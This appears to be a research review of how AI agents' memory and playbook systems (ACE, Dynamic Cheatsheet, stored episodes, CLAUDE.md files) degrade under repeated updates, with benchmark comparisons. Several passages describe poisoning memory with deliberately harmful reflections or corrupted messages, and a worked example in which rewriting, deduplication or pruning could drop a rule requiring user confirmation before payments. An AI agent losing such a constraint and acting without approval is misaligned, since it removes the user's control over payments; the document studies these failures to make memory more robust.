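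The declines from each model's best score are also probably somewhat overstated, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Each problem is worth two points, and GPT-5.5's best score was only one problem above its starting level. Chance is less likely to explain the 22-point falls of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two models that scored highest after 400 steps also fell least from their best, and all four models predate the strongest ones of December 2026.

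### Wrong grouping, lost conditions and overfitting

*Useful Memories* traces the bad lessons to three faults. One is that the editor combines tasks that don't belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to turn every new puzzle into a lesson as it arrived. Its entry about keeping the objects inside a frame gained two extra steps, which told the solver to look outside the frame for an object of the same shape and then mark the centre of the inner object with the outer one's colour. The shape comparison came from one family of puzzles and the coloured mark from another, and no family used both.

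GPT-5.4 could tell the puzzle families apart when it had time. In runs where it could keep puzzles unchanged, it collected examples of all six families, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. An editor that must write a lesson after every batch has to decide which puzzles belong together long before it has seen that many.

Lessons can also lose the conditions under which they apply. ExpeL, another memory system, keeps a list of rules ranked by votes. In an ALFWorld run, its top rule was originally advice for tasks of the form "examine X with Y": find both objects, then use the direct interaction between them. After 200 updates by GPT-5-nano, the rule began "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which is too general to help with any task. The ranking still favoured it, because each edit added a vote and the rewritten rule kept its old votes, raising the total from 28 to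 99.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) supports the idea that lessons become harmful when they omit the conditions under which they apply. Narrowing the scope of harmful lessons repaired only some of them while keeping their useful content. The agent had summarized each lesson from a single episode and appended it to memory, so a lesson can lack its conditions when it is first written, before any rewriting.

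The remaining fault is overfitting. When the researchers repeatedly fed the editor puzzles from one family, the solver still did well on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Zhang and colleagues' playbook system produced a similarly narrow entry on ALFWorld, for tasks in which the agent heats an object and puts it somewhere. The entry was an instruction to put the hot mug straight into the cabinet, although other tasks of this type involve different objects and destinations, such as a shelf or countertop. The system had added that entry without rewriting the rest, so incremental updates don't prevent overfitting.

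### Which part of an update does the damage

To separate the possible causes, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same ARC-AGI puzzles in the same order and changed what the editor could see or do. The editor had to update the memory after every puzzle. The table shows the solver's accuracy after 400 steps. Without memory, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6%.

| What the editor may do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite entries (the default) | 43.2 |
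| Only add entries, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Nothing; the solver reads the raw episodes | 76.6 |

The first two rows seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that in-place rewriting (changing the text of existing entries) is the most damaging single step. Accuracy rose by only 6.8 points when the editor could no longer rewrite, which is no more than the standard deviation of the default score over ten runs. Hiding the old entries then added 20 points.

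However, the editor in the second row could neither rewrite nor delete entries, so that comparison mixes a helpful restriction (no rewriting) with a harmful one (no deleting). The default differs from the add-and-delete version only in allowing rewriting, and banning it raised the score by 20.8 points. By this measure, rewriting and visible old entries did about equal damage. The difference of 0.8 points is less than half a problem on a 50-problem test, too small to show which was worse.

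Results with eight puzzles per update favour the paper's conclusion. Banning rewriting while allowing deletion still raised accuracy, from 47.8% to 66.0%. Hiding the old entries did not help. Halfway through the stream, the solver scored 56% with hidden entries and 58% with visible ones. The run with hidden entries never reached step 400, because the editor couldn't see its earlier entries and stored duplicates that eventually overflowed the context window. Old entries seem to mislead the editor mainly when it updates very often, whereas rewriting did harm at both batch sizes.

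In the ARC-AGI system, the damage came from entries that the editor chose to merge or reword. Careless copying is an unlikely cause, because the editor can keep an old entry unchanged by giving its number. Incremental updates also allow merging and rewording. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, shows the effect of replacement in a simpler setting, free-text loops on GPT-4o-mini. Inserted text diverted a loop far more often when it overwrote the previous text than when the model only read it once.

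The researchers attribute the last gap in the table, from 70.0% to 76.6%, to information the editor lost when it first turned a solution into a lesson. But the raw episodes in that row contained working code. Raw episodes written in prose scored 70.4%, almost the same as the lessons in the row above. So the gap may reflect the advantage of code over prose rather than information lost in the first summary.

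### Keeping the raw episodes

The obvious remedy is to keep the records the lessons came from. In another ARC-AGI experiment, the agent had one store for raw episodes and one for lessons. At each step it could keep an episode, delete an entry, or consolidate several episodes into a lesson. The researchers compared agents that chose freely, agents that had to consolidate at every step and could not carry episodes over to the next step, and agents with consolidation turned off.

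According to the abstract, agents that could choose whether to consolidate were twice as accurate as those that had to. The agents with a choice filled the episode store quickly and wrote few lessons. The solver kept nearly all of the gain when it could read only the episodes, but did no better than with no memory when it could read only the lessons. Agents with consolidation turned off did at least as well as those that could choose.

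A ten-run comparison with GPT-5.4 gives less support for letting agents choose when to consolidate. After 400 steps, with an update after every puzzle, agents that could choose scored 49.0%, against 43.2% for agents forced to consolidate. But they scored lower than the forced agents with eight puzzles per update (39.8% against 47.8%) and with 32 (55.4% against 59.0%). The evidence for keeping raw episodes is stronger, because they gave 76.6% and their value didn't decline over the stream.

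On ALFWorld, averaged over four repeats, GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% when it could read every stored record. It completed 69.1% with Agent Workflow Memory and 57.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, and Zhang and colleagues' playbooks also did worse than the stored records. The records helped less on AppWorld, where they raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 52% to 59% but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 68% to 66%.

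In the ALFWorld and AppWorld tests, each record was a model's summary of one episode rather than the raw episode, and later updates did not change it. These results therefore support writing each record once and not revising it, which is a weaker requirement than storing everything the agent saw.

Stored episodes also allow repairs, because an editor can check a doubtful lesson against its source. Without the source, an error can lead to more errors. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of memory compaction, describes agents that reconstruct a bad memory on demand instead of just losing a good one. It also covers systems that place summaries above intact originals. In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), each new memory entry points to its source record, and a model trained for the job later rewrites whole groups of entries.

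The collection grows with every task, so the solver eventually can't read all of it. *Useful Memories* accepts that agents will need some abstraction in the long run. Updating less often helps in the meantime. With forced consolidation, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0% when it saw 32 puzzles per update, compared with 43.2% when it saw one. This is the expected result if each update loses some information, though larger batches also make it easier to see which puzzles belong together.

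### Consolidation that preserved knowledge

Some agents have condensed their records repeatedly and kept most of the content. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one such agent, Hippocam, in *Use and Disuse*. Hippocam summarizes its older work and later summarizes those summaries together with newer material. The summaries cover its working history, although each has a separate part for facts and lessons. The tests used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and every result comes from a single run.

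On ToolBench, where the agent has to choose the right one of 50 programming interfaces, Hippocam answered 78.7% of 300 tasks correctly. Accuracy fell to 65.7% in a comparison run that replaced the repeated summarizing with cutting the oldest text whenever space ran short. Summarizing was thus better than deletion, but the comparison doesn't show how it would compare with keeping the full history.

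Zeng and colleagues also tracked individual facts and lessons from one summary to the next. Of the items with no detected use between summaries, 95.8% kept their exact text and only 0.1% disappeared. If these rates held independently through 50 rounds, about 95% of the unused items would still be present, but only 12% would never have changed. On ALFWorld, 63.2% of items with no detected use kept their exact text from one summary to the next.

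Hippocam's good results also depend partly on access to the original messages. It stores the messages behind every summary, and the agent can open them with a recall tool. On a test of facts that change over time, accuracy was 41.0% with the tool and 27.0% without it. Even so, in some failures a summary had lost an update, and in others the agent had the right evidence but still chose the outdated value.

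Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on facts from ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night the model read the day's transcript and added, updated or merged entries in a memory with a size limit. After the tenth night it answered 76% of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 14% when the memory held only the most recent messages that fitted. On new tasks similar to earlier conversations, it acted on 64% of the relevant facts about the user, compared with 8% when it had only recent messages.

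Recall ranged from 59% to 89% depending on how many nights had passed since the conversation, with no downward trend over time. However, ten updates are too few to rule out slow loss. An editor that keeps 98% of details each time would still have 82% after ten nights, and the scores varied too much to reveal a decline of that size. The memory also contained facts about users, which an editor can store almost unchanged, whereas the ARC-AGI editors had to work out general rules and decide where each one applied.

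Claude Opus 5.5 was good at rejecting obvious nonsense but let plausible errors into its memory. When Zou corrupted 40% of the messages with passages from *Moby-Dick*, the model left the passages out of its memory and recall didn't change. In another test, Zou altered details in 40% of the messages, and recall fell to 60%. The agent correctly answered only 40% of the questions for which the transcript held both a corrupted message and an intact one with the right answer. It had often stored the false detail as fact.

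## Playbooks edited one entry at a time

If much of the damage comes from a model rewording text it already has, an editor that writes only new entries should avoid that damage. Zhang and colleagues built Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) around such incremental updates.

### The update, step by step

ACE has three roles. The Generator is the solver. The Reflector and the Curator share the editor's job. The Reflector works out what to learn from a task, and the Curator decides what to write down. One model can play all three roles.

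Each playbook entry holds one strategy, fact or common mistake, along with an identifier and two counters:

b = (id, h, k, text)

Here h and k count how often the Reflector has tagged the entry as helpful or harmful. One update goes as follows:

1. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context. On the financial tests it also lists the identifiers of the entries it found relevant.
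2. The Reflector reads the attempt and any feedback, such as test results or the correct answer. It diagnoses the error, states a lesson, and tags the entries that the Generator used as helpful, harmful or neutral. It can refine the reflection over up to five rounds.
3. The Curator compares the lesson with the playbook and outputs a list of changes, which may be empty.
4. Code adds the new entries under fresh identifiers and raises the counters.
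5. Code converts each entry to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removes near-duplicates. Developers can run this step after every update or only when the playbook outgrows the context window.

In symbols, D(t+1) = Merge(D(t), Δ(t)), where Merge is code and the model writes only the changes, Δ(t).

In an example from the AppWorld prompts, an agent had to total the payments a user sent to roommates. It guessed who the roommates were from the payment descriptions and got 79 instead of 1,068. The Curator then added one entry with the instruction to look up relationships in the phone's contacts.

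Zhang and colleagues describe existing entries as "updated in place", but the Curator prompts they print offer a single operation, ADD. Their only example of such an update is raising a counter. *AgentStream* (2026), a test of agents on streams of tasks, likewise prompts its Curator only to add entries and forbids it to regenerate the playbook. With these prompts, the Curator cannot correct a wrong entry, only add a better one beside it.

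### Two updates of the office playbook

For example, the office agent starts with 20 entries, with all counters at zero. The agent pays an invoice with the user's confirmation, and the bank cuts the payment reference short. The Reflector tags entry 7, which told the agent to include the supplier's name, as harmful. It tags entry 20, the rule about confirmation, as helpful. The Curator outputs one new entry about the 18-character limit.

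On the next task the agent books a third-floor room, but only after finding reception closed on its first try. The Reflector tags entry 12 as helpful, and the Curator adds an entry about opening hours. The playbook now has 22 entries, including these:

| Entry | Helpful | Harmful | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | Put the supplier's name and the invoice number in the payment reference. |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | Book third-floor rooms through reception; the calendar does not show them. |
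| 20 | 1 | 0 | Never send a payment without the user's confirmation. |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | The bank cuts references off after 18 characters, so enter only the invoice number. |
| 22 | 0 | 0 | Reception closes at five, so ask for a room before then. |

Entry 20 keeps its exact wording because no model had to write it out again. If the editor had rewritten the whole document each time, it would have reproduced entry 20 twice, and could have softened it to "check details with the user" either time. ACE's Curator can't do that, even if it makes mistakes or tends strongly to summarize, because it outputs only entries 21 and 22.

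Entries 7 and 21 still contradict each other. The counters suggest which one to follow, but only if the developer shows them to the Generator.

### Where entries can still be lost

One risk is that removing duplicates will delete a constraint. Suppose the Curator later adds "Send payments promptly once the user has confirmed the amount." Only entry 20 forbids anything, but the two entries share much of their vocabulary and topic, so their embeddings may be close. The code could then treat them as duplicates and keep the newer one, deleting entry 20.

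Zhang and colleagues varied the similarity threshold on FiNER, a test in which the model labels figures in financial reports with one of 139 types. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 77.0% at a threshold of 50%, 73.9% at 70% and 78.6% at 90%. Zhang and colleagues call the effect mild, but the 4.7-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is more than half of ACE's gain on that test. FiNER has no constraints like the payment one, so you can't tell from its scores whether such rules survive.

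Pruning is another risk. When the playbook exceeds a maximum length, ACE merges and removes older or low-utility entries. On FiNER, the limit hardly affected accuracy, which was 78.6% with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 78.3% with 100,000. But a pruning rule based on age or use could remove entry 20, which is old and is tagged only when there is a payment to make.

A bad Reflector causes a different kind of harm by adding false lessons to the playbook, which the code then preserves. Zhang and colleagues tested this on FiNER by using a deliberately harmful Reflector at regular intervals. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% with no playbook and 78.3% with an undisturbed one. Its score was 77.0% with harmful reflections every tenth step and 76.1% with them every fifth step. It fell below the no-playbook baseline, to 66.7%, only when the reflections were harmful at every step.

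The Reflector doesn't have to be a strong model either. Accuracy was 76.6% with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B in that role and 78.5% with the stronger GPT-5.1. These runs were probably a favourable case, since the Reflector could see the correct answers in the run that scored 78.3%.

### Scores on AppWorld and the financial tests

The main results are for DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, which has an easier and a harder test set. A scenario is a group of similar tasks and counts as complete only if the agent completes all of them. "Offline" means ACE built the playbook from training tasks beforehand, and "online" means it updated the playbook while working through the test. All figures are percentages.

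| Method | Easier: tasks | Easier: scenarios | Harder: tasks | Harder: scenarios | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 63.7 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 21.6 | 42.4 |
| ACE offline, with correct answers | 76.2 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| ACE offline, without them | 75.0 | 64.3 | 54.4 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| ACE online, from an empty playbook | 67.9 | 51.8 | 61.4 | 43.2 | 56.1 |
| ACE online, after offline training | 69.6 | 53.6 | 66.0 | 48.9 | 59.5 |
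| Dynamic Cheatsheet online | 65.5 | 58.9 | 52.3 | 30.8 | 51.9 |

ACE did nearly as well without the correct answers as with them, because the agent could also learn from the error messages AppWorld produces when code fails.

Zhang and colleagues report that ACE scored 59.5%, 7.6 points above Dynamic Cheatsheet's 51.9%. According to their ablation, the 59.5% includes offline training. ACE scored 56.1% when it started with an empty playbook, which cuts the lead to 4.2 points if Dynamic Cheatsheet also started empty.

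Dynamic Cheatsheet did better on one measure, completing 58.9% of the easier scenarios against ACE's 53.6%. That is a difference of three scenarios out of 56. ACE's advantage came mostly from the harder set.

ACE kept most of its offline gain without the Reflector and repeated passes over the training tasks. It averaged 55.1%, which is 12.7 points above the baseline, compared with 17.0 points above when it used both.

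ACE also beat the baseline with other models. Online, it raised GPT-OSS-120B from 34.6% to 42.2% and GPT-5.1 from 54.2% to 65.8% (on the easier set only). On a medical diagnosis test, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1 from 75.2% to 90.2%, while the prompt optimizer GEPA raised it to 76.4%. The two methods scored almost the same on a test of writing database queries, at 52.9% and 52.2%.

A playbook can lower accuracy when feedback is poor. On the finance test FiNER, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% with no playbook but 67.3% with one updated online without correct answers, slightly below Dynamic Cheatsheet's 68.3%. A wrong label raises no error, so the Reflector has little evidence to work from and may record a mistake as a lesson. Under the same conditions, however, GPT-5.1 rose from 73.5% to 75.2% and GPT-OSS-120B from 66.6% to 70.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 also rose from 67.5% to 78.5% on Formula, a test of financial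 calculations.

### Incremental against full updates

These comparisons are between whole systems, so they can't isolate the effect of the update rule. The ablation mentioned earlier varied only that rule, and ACE averaged 56.9% with full rewriting and 70.3% with incremental updates. Converted into counts, the results for DeepSeek-V3.1 on the easier AppWorld set were 113 of 168 tasks completed with full rewriting and 128 with incremental updates. It completed 26 of 56 scenarios with full rewriting and 36 with incremental updates.

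This is good evidence that full rewriting did harm in this system, but it doesn't show how. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to context collapse but don't report how long the rewritten playbooks were. The playbooks might have shrunk suddenly, or stayed the same length and become less accurate.

Chance may also have affected the results. The incremental configuration scored 70.3% in the ablation, and what appears to be the same configuration scored 67.6% in the sensitivity analysis. That 2.7-point difference is much smaller than the 13.4-point gap, but the comparison used only one model and one test set.

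Protecting the playbook doesn't protect text that a model derives from it. *SpecForge* (2026), which concerns behavioural specifications for code, used ACE as a comparison method. At each step, a model rewrote the specifications of all the code's components from the updated playbook. After one rewrite, the overall score fell from 0.670 to 0.604, partly because two specifications that had been fully correct no longer were. The run ended two steps later with a score of only 0.717.

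### Savings in time and money

Writing only the changes is much faster. In the online FiNER test, Zhang and colleagues measured 65,104 seconds for Dynamic Cheatsheet's updates and 5,503 for ACE's, or 91.5% less. Tokens cost $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet and $2.90 for ACE. Offline on AppWorld, ACE took 9,517 seconds and GEPA took 53,898.

The paper's counts of rollouts, or attempts at a task, conflict. In the main comparison, ACE needed 357 rollouts and GEPA needed 1,434, but in the appendix ACE needed 2,075 and GEPA needed 1,455. A GEPA rollout in the appendix uses about seven times as many input tokens as an ACE rollout, so each model call there probably counts as a rollout for ACE, while each complete attempt counts as one for GEPA.

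Token totals are easier to compare. ACE used 39.3 million input tokens and GEPA used 204.1 million. But that ACE run used one pass over the training tasks and one round of reflection, while the 59.4% score came from a setting that allowed up to five of each.

GEPA used about two thirds of its input tokens to test candidate prompts before accepting them. ACE adds the Curator's entries without such a test, which saves money but leaves a harmful entry in place until something else removes it.

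A long playbook also costs more to use. On AppWorld, the agent read about 366,000 input tokens per task with ACE's playbook and 169,000 with GEPA's prompt. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and this discount cut ACE's input bill by 82.6%. GEPA's prompt would qualify for a discount too, so the long playbook would still cost more than the short prompt.

### ACE against stored records

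*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports an independent test of ACE. It compares ACE with Dynamic Cheatsheet and with giving the solver all the stored records of earlier tasks, each summarized once and never revised. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Test and model | No memory | Stored records | ACE with labels | ACE without labels | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
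|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 85 | 79 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 56 | 60 | 50 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 83 | 73 | 81 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 76 | 65 | 68 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5-mini | 14 | 23 | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 57 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 60 | 74 | 64 |

Without labels, ACE beat Dynamic Cheatsheet in four rows, tied in one and lost in two. The largest gap, 79% against 58%, was with GPT-5.4-mini on ALFWorld. These results fit the same paper's ablation, in which banning rewrites improved the memory. But the stored records beat unlabelled ACE in six of the seven rows, and on AppWorld GPT-5.4-mini scored 52% with unlabelled ACE, the same as with no memory.

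Incremental updates seem to preserve lessons better than rewriting the whole playbook does, but the lessons are often less useful than the records they came from.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower on AppWorld when ACE had access to the correct answers (60%) than when it did not (74%). Better evidence should not make the lessons worse, so the 14-point drop suggests that a playbook's quality varies a lot from one run to the next.

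### Good and bad playbooks from the same procedure

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*. They ran ACE with three open models on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, in eleven combinations of model, test and feedback. For each combination, they built three playbooks from the same training tasks in different orders. They called a playbook harmful if the agent scored more than five points lower with it than without it.

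Of the eleven first playbooks, five helped, two made little difference and four were harmful. On AppWorld, Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 without a playbook. When the Reflector could see the result of each unit test, the model scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three playbooks. When the Reflector could see only whether a task had passed, all three playbooks lowered the score, by as much as 69.6 points.

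Much of the harm on AppWorld came from entries about how to finish a task. One included the instruction "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument", but many AppWorld tasks expect no answer. With such rules in its prompt, Qwen3.8-27B gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without the rules. The Reflector tagged the entry as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. The Reflector wrote no such rule when it was shown which unit tests had failed.

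Pham and colleagues also tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites the whole document, and it scored higher than ACE. Across the eight combinations tested with both systems, ACE averaged 51.6, Dynamic Cheatsheet 61.3, and the agent without a playbook 53.8. One combination, Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld with pass-or-fail feedback, accounts for most of the gap. Without it, the averages are 56.3 for ACE, 58.2 for Dynamic Cheatsheet and 50.3 for no playbook.

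This result weakens any claim that incremental updates are enough to produce a better playbook, but it doesn't show that rewriting preserves text better. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrote its memory once per batch of tasks rather than after every task, so it had fewer chances to lose text. It may also have benefited from being able to drop bad rules, which ACE could not do. The large swings between runs also make all comparisons based on a single run less certain, including the ablation by Zhang and colleagues.

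The helpful and harmful counters were of little use for finding bad entries. Pham and colleagues cut the playbooks to 40% of their length, keeping the entries with the best tags. The shortened playbook was still harmful in three of the four combinations where the first playbook had been harmful. They then divided the playbooks into groups of related entries and measured each group's effect on success. The rank correlation between tags and measured effects was only 0.21. The Reflector has a record of the agent following an entry and finishing the task, but no record of how the same task would have gone without the entry.

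Their remedy, Randomized Block Curation, supplies that comparison. It sorts a playbook's entries into eight blocks by topic and runs practice tasks, including each block with probability one half. The effect of block j is

θ(j) = E[success | block j included] − E[success | block j left out]

The method shortens several playbooks by keeping only the blocks with positive effects. It then tests the shortened playbooks, the full ones and an empty one on fresh practice tasks, and uses whichever scores best. The ACE average over the eleven combinations rose from 51.2 to 67.2, and no score fell more than 0.8 points below that of an agent without a playbook.

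Most of that gain comes from choosing among finished playbooks, since picking the best full playbook, or none, already averaged 66.1. The method also needs practice tasks with a measurable outcome, and it could drop the office agent's payment rule if that measure didn't account for unapproved payments.

### Whether a failure shapes the edit

ACE assumes that an editor model that reads about a failure will write something that prevents it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this assumption, first on public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. For most modifications, the system picks one of the agent's failed tasks at random. A model then diagnoses the failure and proposes an improvement, which a coding agent carries out. If the failure guides the edit, the new version should solve that task more often than the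 other tasks its parent failed.

Over 145 modifications, the new agents showed no advantage on the chosen task, solving it 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight points or more. The result is plausibly because the diagnosing model is instructed to propose something general, and the coding agent that implements the proposal never sees the failure.

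Editing the playbook directly from a failure worked better. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, revised a three-line playbook after seeing one question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer. With the revised playbook, it answered that question correctly in 51.9% of cases, compared with 27.4% for the other questions it had failed. Yet overall accuracy fell by 19.0 points on average, because the model now got 31% of its previously correct answers wrong.

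Much of this damage came from changes to a line that set the length and format of answers and had nothing to do with the failure. Revisions that kept the line word for word lost 4.9 points on average, and those that changed it lost 26.0. The revisions that kept it may have been more cautious in other ways, and a more lenient scoring method with longer outputs halved the total loss. Still, a model rewriting just three lines often damaged this unrelated one.

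The editor could also misdiagnose a failure. In another version of the playbook, He planted a rule to write counts in words, so the agent answered "five" where the answer key had "5". In six of twelve cases, the editor attributed the error to the agent not following the rule, when following it was the cause. None of the twelve revisions removed the problem, and two made the rule firmer.

A second experiment divided the playbook into seven modules, kept the editor from changing the format line, and scored the results on new questions. For Qwen3-4B, seeing the target failure raised the chance of fixing it by 20 percentage points compared with seeing another failure of the same type. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. With the format line protected, revisions of the original playbook changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most one point.

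This experiment also compared editing one module with rewriting the whole playbook, and the smaller edit had no consistent advantage. The share of correct answers it broke was 0.6 points lower with Qwen3-4B and 2.4 points higher with Phi-4-mini. Over eight updates of a playbook with one planted error, whole rewrites gained 14.5 points, single-module edits 13.3 and GEPA 14.4. These loops rejected any revision that lowered the score on a separate set of questions, so they discarded many bad rewrites. The playbooks were also short. Incremental updates probably matter more when the editor would otherwise have to reproduce hundreds of entries without such a check.

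### A coding agent that uses ACE

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent with a version of ACE built in. Its Reflector runs after every five messages, not after every task. Its Curator can add, update, re-tag or remove entries, so a model can reword or delete an old entry, but only with a command that targets that entry.

OpenDev doesn't show the solver its whole playbook. It ranks the entries by a weighted score and inserts only the top ones into the prompt:

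score = 0.5 × effectiveness + 0.3 × recency + 0.2 × similarity to the current request

This keeps the prompt short, but an entry can be in the file and still be missing from the prompt when the agent needs it. Suppose each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. The office agent's payment rule is old and has few tags, so during a payment it might get 0.5 for effectiveness, 0.1 for recency and 0.9 for similarity, a total of 0.46. A recent, often-used tip about email formatting might get 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, which would total 0.73 and rank it well above the payment rule. The weights suit tips better than constraints, because a tip's past usefulness is a fair guide to its value.

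### Successors that change the update rule

Because ACE's Curator only adds, its playbook keeps growing and keeps its mistakes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEdu-F*, respond with REPAIR, a version whose Curator can also update, merge and delete entries. It may delete an entry only if the harmful count k reaches a minimum and exceeds the helpful count h by a set margin:

k ≥ k(min) and k − h ≥ δ

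Code also periodically removes entries that have never received a tag.

REPAIR also adds a memory of past failures that a task checker has confirmed. Nguyen and colleagues saw the need for this memory in a 500-task run on Formula, where 115 of 142 failures closely resembled at least one later failure. Recording a lesson had often not prevented the next mistake of the same kind. With both additions, REPAIR's accuracy was 80.5% on Formula, compared with 70.0% for add-only ACE, and 59.7% on FiNER, compared with 53.6%. The average AppWorld score rose from 9.28% to 16.28%. These scores don't separate the effect of the new operations from that of the failure memory.

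The deletion rule depends on the same kind of tags that misled ACE in the tests by Pham and colleagues. An entry with 123 helpful tags and no harmful ones could never qualify for deletion, however much damage it did. A constraint that no task has needed yet would have no tags, so the periodic clean-up would remove it. Merging also brings back some of the risk ACE was designed to avoid, because the Curator writes one new entry to replace several old ones.

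*RIZZ* (2026) restricts where a lesson applies. It keeps separate playbooks for narrow branches of work, for families of related tasks and for everything the agent does, and sends each new task to the matching playbooks. A lesson should enter the global playbook only if evidence from several branches supports it. For the office agent, a tip about payment references would stay in the payments playbook and could not interfere with room bookings.

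ACE-RL, from *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), edits the playbook and also trains the solver's weights. To measure the playbook's contribution, the researchers ran the trained solver again and discarded every edit. On AppWorld, keeping the edits raised the success measure by 0.105 over two visits to a task, with a standard error of 0.041. On a set of software repairs, the gain was 0.090 over three visits. On the code-breaking game Mastermind, the benefit faded after the third visit, and by the fifth the solver did slightly better with an empty playbook.

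*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) stores lessons in model weights instead of text. When the agent fails, it writes up to 24 short training examples from its mistake and uses them to train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model. Each lesson has its own adapter, so learning a new one can't overwrite an old one, just as adding an ACE entry doesn't change the others. A router loads the adapter whose original task most resembles the current one.

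With Qwen3.6-27B, the method raised success on GAIA, a test of general assistant work, from 38.8% to 55.8%. It also did better than collecting the agent's reflections in a shared text file. Part of the gain comes from retrying failed tasks, since counting a task as solved if any of three ordinary attempts succeeded already added 10.9 points. Choosing the right lesson also remains a problem. Kansal and colleagues found that the agent did worse with a mismatched adapter than with none. A person can search a playbook to check whether the agent still has its payment rule, but cannot read the rule in a file of weights.

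## Why instruction files grow and go out of date

An editor that only adds entries never garbles the old ones, but it keeps entries that have become useless or wrong. Instruction files in software projects often grow this way. Kushal Chakrabarti measured this growth in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* and named the pattern "catastrophic remembering".

### Growth, mass rewrites and regrowth

Chakrabarti collected every version of the CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GitHub Copilot instruction files in 1,867 public repositories. Software split the files into single instructions and matched each one across versions, which gave 247,694 instruction lifetimes. On average, the number of instructions in a file grew by 226%.

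A minority of fast-growing files pull that average up. The median file grew by only about 19%, and 27% of the repositories with more than one version lost instructions overall. In the latest versions, the median file had 39 instructions and the longest tenth had 131 or more each.

Both people and models edited these files, so models alone can't explain the growth. It is often unclear who made a given change. Of 11 large cuts that Chakrabarti examined closely, six had no coding agent's signature, but an agent can make a change without signing it.

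Of all instruction disappearances, 67.2% happened in mass rewrites, which are commits (saved changes) that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions. The median mass rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and 31% of mass rewrites left the file empty. Only 5% of the commit titles gave the file's length as a reason.

Chakrabarti followed 52 files for ten commits on either side of their first mass rewrite. The median instruction count fell by 73.1% and then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite, but from a much smaller base. As a share of their size just before the rewrite, the files gained about 1.2% per commit afterwards, down from about 2.4%. Ten commits after the rewrite, they were still 60.7% smaller than just before it.

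Some of the growth after a mass rewrite restores instructions that the rewrite removed. Of the new instructions that restated a deleted one, 60% restated one that had been deleted in a mass rewrite.

### Why adding is cheaper than deleting

When an agent makes a mistake, an editor can add a line about it in seconds. But to delete a line safely, the editor needs to know whether it still prevents a mistake, which is hard to test because lines overlap. Suppose two entries in the office agent's playbook both require confirmation before a payment. Removing either one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both allows unapproved payments.

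An editor would have to test every possible subset of the instructions to rule out every interaction between them. A file of 39 instructions has 2^39 subsets, or about 550 billion. An editor who knows why each line is there can skip these tests.

That enormous number applies to finding the best possible file. An editor could remove one line at a time and retest after each removal, which takes 39 rounds of tests. The editor would then keep one of the two payment entries, because a test would fail if both were gone. Each round would still need enough tasks to catch rare mistakes, so even this method takes a lot of testing.

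Chakrabarti's model turns the argument into a formula for the deletion hazard, which is the probability that an editor deletes an instruction at age a, given that it has survived that long:

h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

An instruction's age, a, is the number of commits to the file since somebody added it. Recoverability, ρ(a), is the probability that the editor can still find out why the instruction is there. The other factor, s(a), is the probability that the instruction is excess, meaning that removing it would do no harm.

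The model assumes that recoverability declines geometrically, as ρ(a) = e^(−ba). Fitted to the repositories, b is 0.222, so recoverability halves every 3.1 commits (ln 2 / 0.222). With the fitted excess probability of 0.072, an instruction has about a 5.8% chance of deletion at the first commit after its arrival, 2.4% at the fifth and 0.8% at the tenth. Over all future commits, these chances add up to only about 0.29. By this estimate, 74.5% of instructions are never individually deleted.

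The file therefore grows without limit unless somebody rewrites it. If editors add four instructions per commit, about three of them are never deleted, and the file gains roughly 300 instructions in 100 commits. If every instruction instead had a 3% chance of being deleted at each commit, it would last 33 commits on average, and the file would level off at about 133 instructions.

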